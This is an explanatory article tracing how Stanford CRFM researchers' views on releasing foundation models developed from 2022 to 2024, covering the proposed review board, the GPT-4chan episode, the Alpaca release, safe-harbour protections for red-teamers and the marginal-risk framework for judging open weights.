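# Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models on releasing AI models, 2022 to 2024

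## What releasing a foundation model meant in early 2022

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. For example, users can have OpenAI's language model GPT-3 do a wide range of tasks by describing them in plain words, including many that OpenAI did not specifically train it for. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They found "language model" too narrow, since such models also handle images and other data, and they wanted a term for something unfinished that others build on. Flaws in a foundation model carry over to the products built on it.

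Releasing a foundation model means making all or part of it available to people outside the developer. The field has disagreed since 2019 about how freely developers should do this, and researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) have written about it repeatedly. In May 2022 four of them called for a review board to advise developers on researchers' requests for access. By 2024 two of the four, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, had co-written work in which they stressed the benefits of openly available models and asked for evidence of added risk before any restriction. Whether they had changed their minds depends partly on what "release" meant in early 2022 and what they had already said about it.

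CRFM belongs to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) announced it on 18 August 2021 as a group of more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, directed by the computer scientist Percy Liang. Liang is still director, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang* profile page. In the announcement, Stanford HAI complained that industry held most of the expertise and computing power needed to train foundation models, and that developers often kept back the data and code needed to reproduce them.

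The centre has no single official opinion on release. Its founding report, which introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, has more than 100 authors and notes that not all of them hold all of its views. Statements on release therefore represent only the people who signed them. The report also discloses that, as of July 2022, CRFM had funding from Google and Microsoft, two developers with a stake in the question, but says this money was not directly related to the report.

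### What a developer can hand over

The most consequential thing a developer can release is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, examine its internals and alter it by training it further (fine-tuning). The price of the computer is an obstacle, however. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost between $100,000 and $150,000, compared with more than $4.6 million to train it.

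A developer can also keep the weights and offer access through an API, or application programming interface. The user's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, the May 2022 post that proposed the review board, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues called this the most common way of giving access to an existing model. It is enough for a researcher who wants, for example, to test how a model answers questions about different ethnic groups, but not for one who wants to invent a new method of fine-tuning. Under a more restrictive arrangement, outsiders never use the model themselves and instead ask the developer to run a test and send back the results. The developer then sees everything, but each request has to wait for an employee, which makes research by trial and error impractical.

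Papers, code and training data help outsiders build a model rather than use an existing one. Liang and colleagues counted a paper as a form of release because, if it were detailed enough, a rich organisation could use it to reproduce the model, and misuse it. They thought that papers in practice fell well short of that level of detail, and pointed to the logbook Meta had published to give a sense of what full reproduction involves. Code for training and data processing supplies some of what is missing. The training data, which developers rarely shared, supplies more, and lets researchers remove part of the data, train again and see what changes. None of this is much use without computing power, so the post also listed that among the things a developer might provide.

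Throughout the post, "release" means giving outside researchers access to a model. The post expressly excludes launching products and testing models on users.

A developer can also cut off access to a model it offers through an API, whereas publishing the weights is for practical purposes irreversible. Suppose a customer uses a model to write thousands of fake product reviews. If the customer works through an API, the developer can spot the requests and close the account, which stops the supply of reviews from that model. If the customer has downloaded the weights, the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. It can take the file off its website, but the customer's copy still works, and the customer can pass it on.

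That also holds for accidental publication. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first let people use the model on hosted servers and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. A developer that plans to widen access slowly therefore needs good security.

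In January 2022, *Structured Access*, by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford, gave a name to the case for developers keeping control of their models. Under "structured access", developers arrange controlled, arm's-length use of their systems instead of handing them out (Shevlane 2022). The aim is to let people use the safe capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones out of general circulation. The developer must limit what users may do with the system and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Preventing such workarounds is very hard when the software runs on the user's own hardware, so Shevlane favoured cloud services. Shevlane also conceded that both the interfaces and the institutions around them needed much more work.

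Structured access covers more than an ordinary API. Liang and colleagues noted that a developer could let researchers work directly on the weights inside a computing environment that the developer controls. The researchers would get deeper access and computing power, and the developer would keep its oversight. So in 2022, people who asked for access to weights were not necessarily asking that anyone be able to download them.

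### GPT-2 and the idea of staged release

The standard precedent in these discussions was GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, reported that the model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld it, citing worries about malicious use, and published a much smaller version. Disinformation was a prominent worry because such a model could write plausible false news.

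OpenAI then published four versions of increasing size, in what became known as a staged release. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and looks for harm between steps. The first version, in February, had 124 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report on the release, explained that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

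Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers on language processing reacted largely with hostility in the first days. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but doubted that it warranted the fanfare. His institute had itself adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice. He argued that the field would one day have to handle research with much higher stakes, and that it had no historical examples to learn from unless somebody created some.

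Researchers did gather evidence in the intervals between releases. In August OpenAI reported on work by partners at Cornell University, who had shown people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples beforehand, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said that results of this kind made it more cautious. By November the Cornell team had compared model sizes. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

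Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four ideological groups, including white supremacists and jihadists, and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, the company had estimated that a working system would need about 99.9%, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes when a platform screens huge numbers of posts. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

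How much this proves is open to doubt. For nine months the public had only the smaller models, so a lack of misuse in that time is weak evidence about the largest one, and nobody can tell whether the delay prevented harm or there was none to prevent. It is also unclear how much OpenAI could have achieved by holding back alone. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, though no one had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. A staged release by one developer works only as long as others go along with it, and in 2019 several did. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, had decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs held back the larger versions of its own text generator.

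### What the Stanford researchers wrote in 2021

In the introduction to its founding report, CRFM lamented a loss of openness in AI research. It said deep learning had flourished because researchers routinely published their code and data, and that foundation models were reversing this habit. OpenAI had given a limited pool of people API access to GPT-3 but had not released the model itself, and it had never published the data used to train GPT-2. But CRFM also noted that the field could not agree on when a model was "safe" to release, and called for caution and professional norms.

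The chapter on ethics went into more detail. Its nine authors included Bommasani, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the political scientist Rob Reich, three of the four who would sign the proposal of May 2022. The fourth, Liang, led the report but did not co-write this chapter. The nine began by observing that law tends to come late. Decades passed between the start of the Tuskegee syphilis experiments and the creation of boards to protect human subjects, and in such gaps society has to rely on professional norms. They limited their discussion of norms to models in use, arguing that research models deserved more latitude.

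The chapter recommended that outsiders audit a model while its developer widened access in stages. A developer that decides alone who gets early access can be accused of favouring friends and managing its own publicity, and auditors may fear losing their access if they report unflattering findings. The chapter therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors ensure that people from many disciplines and parts of society could examine the model. The 2022 review board grew out of this proposal.

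The chapter then asked whether release was worth the risk. One benefit it gave was that speakers of languages with few written texts, which commercial providers neglect, can adapt an open model for themselves. On the risk of misuse, it argued that a state or other large organisation that wants to run a disinformation campaign or a cyberattack can probably build a similar model of its own, so withholding one does little to stop it, and such harms should not weigh heavily in the decision. The remaining concern was people who could use a released model but not make one, and who might produce spam, fake reviews or dishonest coursework. On whether the benefits outweighed the harm from this group, the chapter said, "We believe that the answer is yes."

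The reasoning is an early form of the 2024 "marginal risk" test, because it counts only the harm that release adds. One weakness is that the chapter discusses the state agency and the student who cheats, but not the criminal groups and small extremist movements in between, which could do serious damage with a capable model but could not train one. The chapter's "yes" is also not an endorsement of open weights in particular. It considers harm from people able to use "a released model or API" and treats the two together, even though a developer can cut off only the API user.

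Two months later, in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang answered critics of the report. They emphasized access, calling for more of it and for power over the models to be less concentrated in large technology companies. They explained that they had chosen the word "foundation" with builders' duties in mind, because the community had to be able to audit, evaluate and critique these models, and not let companies build them "unchecked and uninspected". They did not say whether this required access to the weights, an API or something else, or who should decide.

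### Where developers stood in spring 2022

By early 2022, developers had taken different approaches to releasing foundation models, which Liang and colleagues described in the May post. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, favoured broadly open release, as did Meta and BigScience, a collaborative project led by Hugging Face. OpenAI still advocated staged release, but while it had published GPT-2's weights in the final stage, it gave the general public only API access to its newer models. Microsoft offered API access only to a restricted set of academic researchers.

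Google and DeepMind were the most closed. They had published papers on their largest models, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, but had given outsiders no access to them, so other researchers could not check the papers' claims by running the models.

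## The May 2022 proposal for a review board, and what followed it

Liang, Bommasani, Creel and Reich published their response to these differences on 17 May 2022. They objected to each developer setting its policy alone, but did not say which developer had the right one. They wrote that the question was "not what a good release policy is, but how the community should decide", and therefore proposed a foundation models review board. The board would deal only with research access, so it would have no say in whether a company launched a chatbot to the public.

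### Why developers should not decide alone

The four authors gave two reasons for shared norms. First, a single developer could do significant harm to society by releasing an unsafe, powerful model. Second, nobody yet knew how severe the risks were, so developers would gain from pooling what they learned instead of each discovering the same harms separately, to its own detriment and the public's. The authors added that companies rushing to make money tend to spend too little on responsible development, and that working together could help correct this.

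In a podcast interview a month later (Potts, 2022), Liang said the problem was "the lack of legitimacy" when each organisation decides by itself, more than any individual decision. He compared releasing models to climate policy, where one country's choices affect all the others.

The post divides the decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. What to release can range from a paper to the weights themselves. The recipients can broadly be colleagues the developer already trusts, people who apply through a public call, or everyone, and the authors designed the board for the applicants. When to release should depend on the results of safety tests, how much time has passed and what other models exist. That last factor is central to the marginal-risk test that Liang and Bommasani later helped to set out. As for how, the authors wanted developers to maintain a release like software, by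 letting users report flaws publicly and telling them when the model changes.

The proposal also called for releasing models in stages, with conditions for widening access. For instance, before a developer opens a model to the general public, there should be time for analysis, and the model should pass a safety standard. Whoever wants to widen access would have to show that the conditions have been met.

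The authors were as concerned with future models as with existing ones. They argued that even if publishing every model was acceptable in 2022, it might not be later, because capabilities were changing quickly and unpredictably. They trusted a process that could adapt more than they trusted any forecast.

Finally, they objected to the common use of "democratisation" to mean giving everybody access to AI. They wrote that democracy is also a way of governing collectively through fair procedures, and they wanted to democratise foundation models in this sense. On that view, a company that puts its model's weights online for all to use has still made the decision for everyone by itself.

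### How the board would handle a request

Suppose a university researcher needs a language model's weights to find out how much of its training text the model has memorised, including people's phone numbers. The proposed procedure has five steps. In the first, the developer posts a call for proposals that lists the models on offer and the research it considers most urgent.

The researcher replies with a two- or three-page proposal that explains what the study would reveal, reports a trial run on a smaller model, and specifies the access and computing time required. The proposal also needs an ethics statement, which in this case would have to cover what happens to any real phone numbers that turn up. If the researcher has sent the same request to another developer, the proposal links to that request so that reviewers can coordinate.

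In the third step, the board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three members, including the developer. The reviewers assess its scientific merit, importance and ethics statement, and can ask the researcher questions. They may also negotiate, for example by suggesting that the researcher work on the weights inside the developer's computing environment. The chairs then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request.

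In the fourth step, the developer decides whether to approve the request. If it does, it provides the access, which completes the process. A developer may depart from the board's recommendation, but the wider community would be able to see that it had. Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to sometimes change a developer's mind.

The board proposed in May 2022 was meant to build norms through many decisions, each about a particular researcher, purpose, model and moment, much as courts build case law through judgments. This works only if outsiders can read the decisions. The proposal left the board to settle how much to publish, but recommended openness unless there was a compelling reason for confidentiality. It called for members from academia, industry and civil society. It argued that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any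 developers might achieve little.

### What an advisory board could not do

The proposal modelled the board on peer review at conferences and the review of grant applications. But a conference can refuse to publish a paper and a funder can withhold money, whereas the board would have nothing to withhold from a developer. The developer would own the model, choose whether to offer it at all, sit among the reviewers and make the final decision. A developer that rejected every request against the board's advice would suffer some embarrassment, but it could avoid even that by never joining. The design did not oblige Google or DeepMind, the most closed developers of the time, to join. People at several of the companies concerned, including Jeff Dean of Google and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, were thanked for their comments, but the proposal named no developer that had agreed to take part.

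The board would have been equally powerless over a developer that released too much. When Meta or EleutherAI publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to request them, so a board has no proposal to review. The design therefore does little about the danger that the May 2022 proposal puts first, which is that one developer will release something harmful. The board could have restrained such a developer only indirectly, once enough cases had produced a norm that the developer chose to follow.

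The proposal was less restrictive than the term "review board" suggests, because in practice the board would mainly have widened access to models that companies kept closed. Researchers would have gained a way to request GPT-3's weights, and those who already had EleutherAI's weights would still have had them.

For products, Liang wanted firmer rules. OpenAI and two smaller developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, had recently published joint best practices for deploying language models. Liang told Potts that this was a first step and that not much had happened since. He wanted companies to commit to safety standards that a model would have to meet before they could deploy it, as countries pledge to reduce their carbon emissions by a certain date.

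### The condemnation of GPT-4chan

Less than three weeks after the proposal, a case arose that the board could not have handled. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model from EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and misogynist abuse is common. He had then let the model post on the same board. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts there, and that Kilcher did not tell users that a machine had written them.

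Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. According to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it. Kilcher had contacted the company beforehand, but its tool for restricting downloads to approved users was not ready.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent. Kilcher called the project a prank. He in effect asked critics about its marginal risk, challenging them to name a concrete harm from GPT-4chan, or even a likely one, that somebody could not also cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, replied in The Gradient that GPT-4chan saved malicious users work because it was ready-made to produce hate speech. He thought Kilcher could have limited access to researchers who applied by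 email, and he endorsed the May post's call for norms.

On 21 June Liang and Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. It had 360 signatures by 5 July, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Bommasani and Kurenkov signed, as did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Like the May post, the statement began with regret over the lack of community norms. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech, but they condemned Kilcher's decision to have bots post thousands of hateful messages while passing for human.

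The statement contained no criticism of EleutherAI for publishing GPT-J, the base model that Kilcher had altered, so someone who favoured open weights could still sign it. Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research at Meta, signed it weeks after Meta had released a large language model to researchers. The statement is therefore poor evidence that Liang, Bommasani or Narayanan opposed open release in 2022.

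Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but also objected to the statement condemning it. He told colleagues that a condemnation of one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quoted the remark, along with Tran's view that there were more civil ways to respond. Liang and Reich do not appear to have replied in public. The statement contains a partial answer, that in the absence of norms the community has to speak up against clearly irresponsible conduct. Tran still had a point, because Liang and Reich had called for fair procedures five weeks earlier, and an applicant to their proposed board would at least have had the chance to answer the reviewers' questions.

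### Alpaca: a release by the centre itself

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues had argued that universities should help establish norms by setting an example. In March 2023 researchers at CRFM, including Liang, had to make their own release decision. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues presented a model that followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's and had cost less than $600 to make. They had fine-tuned a version of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered to approved researchers for non-commercial use, although the weights had already leaked online.

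To make the training data, the team gave OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and answers, and had it generate 52,000 more for under $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with seven billion parameters, took three hours on eight high-end chips and cost under $100. Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 cases and OpenAI's in 89. The team acknowledged that the test was small, and Alpaca seemed more prone than OpenAI's model to making things up.

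The team published the data and the training recipe straight away and opened a web demonstration. It intended to publish the weights too, but first asked Meta for guidance. The team allowed only academic use because of Meta's licence, because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models, and because the team had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

Taori and colleagues explained that academics had no easily accessible model close to the best commercial ones, and that Alpaca would let researchers run controlled experiments on the faults of such systems. The recipe would also show malicious people how easily they could make such a model, but the team thought this might speed up work on defences, and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risks. They added that, once the recipe was public, releasing the weights would create "minimal further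 risk" because the recipe was so simple.

That is partly reasonable, but the authors themselves had chosen to publish the recipe. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, every release can look harmless even when the releases together add up to a substantial risk.

The demonstration was easier to control. It used a filter against harmful content and put a hidden watermark in its text so that others could detect that text. The team shut it down on 21 March, about a week after the launch, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, and said that it had mostly served its purpose. The code stayed online. By early April more than 2,400 users had copied it, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), and a Stanford graduate had published a spin-off that could run on a $55 computer. The team eventually released the weights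 as a file of differences that is usable only in combination with Meta's original LLaMA weights, according to tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page.

By the standards of the May post, the team did well to publish its reasoning, release the assets in stages, withdraw the only one it could, and say it hoped to help develop community norms. But it described no outside review apart from consulting Meta about the weights. Liang's group had set its release policy independently, a practice he had called a problem among developers ten months earlier.

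### What became of the board

By then the board was no longer being discussed, and it seems never to have been set up. In June 2022 Potts (2022), in *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years*, described the centre as focused on benchmarks for foundation models. Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023), in *Year in Review 2022*, listed the articles on release norms among the centre's work but did not mention a board, although Liang was a co-author. About a year later, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, still referred to the board as something CRFM "has proposed". Liang and Bommasani were both co-authors of that paper and would have known if the board had started work.

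CRFM did set up an advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The board helps to design the index and does not review requests for access to models. Stanford HAI reported that companies scored an average of 37 points out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023.

Nobody built the board proposed in 2022, possibly because of its design. Developers that published their weights had no use for it, and others had little to gain from letting outsiders comment on their refusals. Researchers continued to cite the post, including in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) and *Beyond Release* (2025).

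The safe-harbour proposal kept the idea of independent review but addressed a somewhat different problem. By 2024 anyone could open an account and use the leading models, but the terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing work. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers but often didn't reply to applicants they rejected, and researchers had the impression that it helped to know somebody at OpenAI. Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, which they admitted were an imperfect sample.

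"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. To distinguish researchers from malicious users, the company could let universities and other trusted bodies approve people in advance. Each body would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who used Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to delegate approval could instead give anyone whose account it suspended a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review.

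Delegation would take more power from developers than the 2022 board would have, because a university would choose the researchers. Longpre and colleagues blurred this difference by calling the board "independent" and saying that review boards would hand the selection to third parties. The 2022 design gave the developer a seat and the final decision. A safe harbour would do less than the board in one respect, because it protects people who already have access and does not by itself provide more. The researcher studying memorisation would be safe from suspension but would still not have the weights. Longpre and colleagues also conceded that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones.

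The proposal had at least one early effect. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour for conventional security research to cover academic research on model safety. Much independent testing, according to the paper, concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2. Because Llama 2's weights were open, researchers could download it and test it on their own computers without the risk of a company closing their account, which gave them some of the independence that the review board had not delivered.

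Stanford HAI reported in November 2024 that other experts, at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, had also called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Companies have since come to rely more on such evaluators to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access as still dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to an API. Evaluators rarely see a model more than a few weeks before its launch, and developers sometimes update it during testing, which invalidates earlier results.

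The European Union has gone further with its Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for third-party evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a set of access levels to fill that gap. The code gives outside access legal backing that the 2022 board would have lacked, but only for people who test models for serious dangers, a much narrower group than the researchers for whom Liang and colleagues designed the board.

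## How the 2024 paper judged the risk of open weights

Liang and colleagues designed their review board for models that researchers had to request access to. Within ten months of the proposal, people could download two important new models and run them on their own computers.

Stability AI released the first of these, the image generator Stable Diffusion, to the public on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that one crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use. The company included a filter for unwanted images, but users could easily adjust its settings, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

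The second was LLaMA, the Meta model that CRFM researchers used for Alpaca. Meta began approving researchers' applications for the weights in February 2023, and within days somebody had posted them on 4chan for anyone to download. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta stood by its release strategy but appeared to be sending takedown requests. Meta's arrangement resembled the one Liang and colleagues wanted, except that no outside board advised on the applications. A board would probably not have prevented the leak, because a single approved researcher could still have posted the weights.

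On 6 June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to account for the leak of LLaMA. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and can keep a few corporations from dominating AI. But they thought developers could control centralised models better, and complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks. They noted that people had already used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes of real people. In one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone's supposed son asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. This is evidence that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but not that it would lead to more fraud, since a swindler can easily write such a note without help.

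### From guardrails to marginal risk

Six days later, three Stanford researchers (Bommasani, Liang and Daniel Zhang) and two from Princeton (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan) responded to a request for comments on AI accountability from the US telecommunications agency NTIA. In their comment, which Stanford HAI (2023) published, they cited both the senators' letter and the May 2022 post. They argued that open-source models could advance transparency, innovation and the distribution of power while keeping harm low, provided the government encouraged responsible development.

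The five also doubted that closing models made them safer. Outsiders who cannot examine a model may miss its flaws, such as a tendency to repeat credit card numbers from its training data. The five added that a variety of capable open models would keep products from all depending on the same model.

The researchers asked the government to fund research on the risks of open-source models and on guardrails against them. They also wanted it to require developers to evaluate such models transparently before release, and to hold companies that build consumer products on them to existing safety rules. They recommended strengthening the likely targets of deliberate misuse, for example by encouraging social media platforms to do more against disinformation. The evaluations would have been compulsory, unlike the 2022 review board. But the researchers proposed no standard that a model had to meet,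 so a developer could have published alarming results and released the model anyway.

Kapoor, Bommasani, Liang and Narayanan organised Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, held online on 21 September 2023. In *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned that a closed path could concentrate power to a degree unprecedented in the history of capitalism. They acknowledged that bad actors might find open models easier to misuse, and added that "open doesn't mean a free for all".

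Klyman writes in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* that most speakers favoured openness. William Isaac of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that releasing highly capable systems was "not costless". Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had studied ways of getting round models' safety filters, saw no guarantee that closed models were more secure. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, suggested asking first whether regulation was necessary "given the marginal risk of foundation models relative to the counterfactual", and then whether open models needed special treatment.

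Five months later, on 27 February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which set out a method based on Ho's question. The 25 authors included Liang, Narayanan and eight of the workshop's 13 speakers. Several worked for organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, and none worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

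### What makes a model open

Kapoor and colleagues defined an open foundation model as one whose weights are widely available. The developer may still keep the code and training data private, restrict users by age and forbid certain uses. The definition does not require staged release or rule it out, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, became an open model too. They based the definition on weights because many of the risks attributed to open models arise when developers give up exclusive control over them.

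They identified five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- **Broader access.** Developers can restrict who may download the weights, but, as the LLaMA leak showed, such restrictions are hard to enforce.
- **Greater customisability.** Users can fine-tune a model or compress it. They can also train away its safeguards, although this is sometimes possible with closed models that allow fine-tuning.
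- **Local use.** A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer.
- **No way to withdraw the model.** Existing copies stay in use.
- **Little monitoring by the developer.** Companies that host models for others know which ones their customers run, however, so they could help.

The same properties produce the benefits. A closed developer alone decides what its model may say, whereas users of an open model can change its behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues did not qualify this benefit, though users who can change a model's behaviour can also remove its safeguards. They were more cautious about innovation. Businesses can adapt open models to confidential data, and others have improved them for particular languages. But open developers generally lack the records of user conversations that closed developers use to improve their models,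 and there are fewer economies of scale because everyone customises their own version.

Scientists need weights to study a model's internal workings, and a downloaded copy lets them repeat an experiment even if the developer retires the model. Some research also requires the training data, such as testing whether a model amplifies the biases in that data. Journalists and auditors can examine an open model too, but they cannot learn from its weights how much energy the developer used, how it treated its workers or what effect the model has had on the public.

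Finally, open models can increase competition among companies that build products, and make it less likely that one flaw will cause all those products to fail together. Competition among model developers is harder to achieve because training is expensive. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Open models are also unlikely to make the market for these chips less concentrated. The authors conceded that the size of the economic benefits was "largely undocumented", and asked competition regulators to measure it.

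### The six steps

In the paper, marginal risk is the additional risk of intentional misuse that open models create beyond closed models or existing technology. For example, a language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus may add little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, adapting a procedure from computer security in which analysts describe possible attackers and their methods before choosing defences. The framework can be applied, for example, to spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to the victim.

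1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. Here it might be an unskilled scammer who has a model write the emails.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** How common and how damaging is spear-phishing without open models?
3. **Examine existing defences.** Email services and operating systems already block many scams, whether a person or a model wrote the message.
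4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks whether open models let scammers get past those defences or do more damage than they otherwise could.
5. **Consider new defences.** Email providers may be able to improve their filters, possibly with the help of open models.
6. **State uncertainties and assumptions.** If the analysis assumes that writing emails is a major expense for scammers, it should say so, because the work may already be cheap.

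The result depends on whether the analyst, in the fourth step, compares an open model with the status quo or with a closed release of the same model. For the second comparison, the paper called for testing the closed model's safeguards rather than assuming they work.

### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework to seven earlier studies that discussed openness, one for each of seven misuse vectors (specific ways of doing harm). They used Hazell on spear-phishing, Musser on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice-cloning scams, and Lakatos on non-consensual intimate imagery. For cybersecurity, they scored only the part on cyberattacks in a wider report, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). For child sexual abuse material, they used *Generative ML and CSAM*,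 a joint study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the organisation Thorn.

In the table of their scores, "yes" means the study clearly addressed a step, "partly" means it addressed the step in part, and "no" means it left the step out.

| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | yes | partly | no | no | partly | no |
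| Cybersecurity | partly | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| Disinformation | yes | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Biological weapons | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Voice-cloning scams | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Intimate imagery | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
| Child sexual abuse material | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Most of the studies described a threat clearly but did not establish what open models added to it. Musser, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and keep platforms from detecting them, which Kapoor and colleagues thought would probably cost far more than the writing. Gopal and colleagues examined whether people without training could obtain and create a pandemic virus, but did not compare the model's help with what those people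 could find online. Two studies from January 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, made that comparison with the models of the time and found no significant increase in access to the necessary information.

The study of child sexual abuse material was complete because it covered both the situation before open models and the changes they brought. It found that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and it described the laws and the databases of known images that platforms use to remove such material. It also showed that most of the computer-generated images came from Stable Diffusion and its derivatives, and that people had disabled the watermark meant to identify them. More such images would make it harder for investigators to find real children in danger, and offenders could claim that real photographs were artificial.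 The study also assessed possible remedies and their weaknesses.

This review is narrower than the paper's conclusion about "current research" suggests. One study cannot represent a whole field, and the selection rule did not require a study to compare open models with anything else. Kapoor and colleagues therefore marked several studies down for lacking a comparison they were not designed to make. They partly acknowledged this, saying that an incomplete score did not make a study flawed, only insufficient on its own to show increased marginal risk.

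### Two cases side by side

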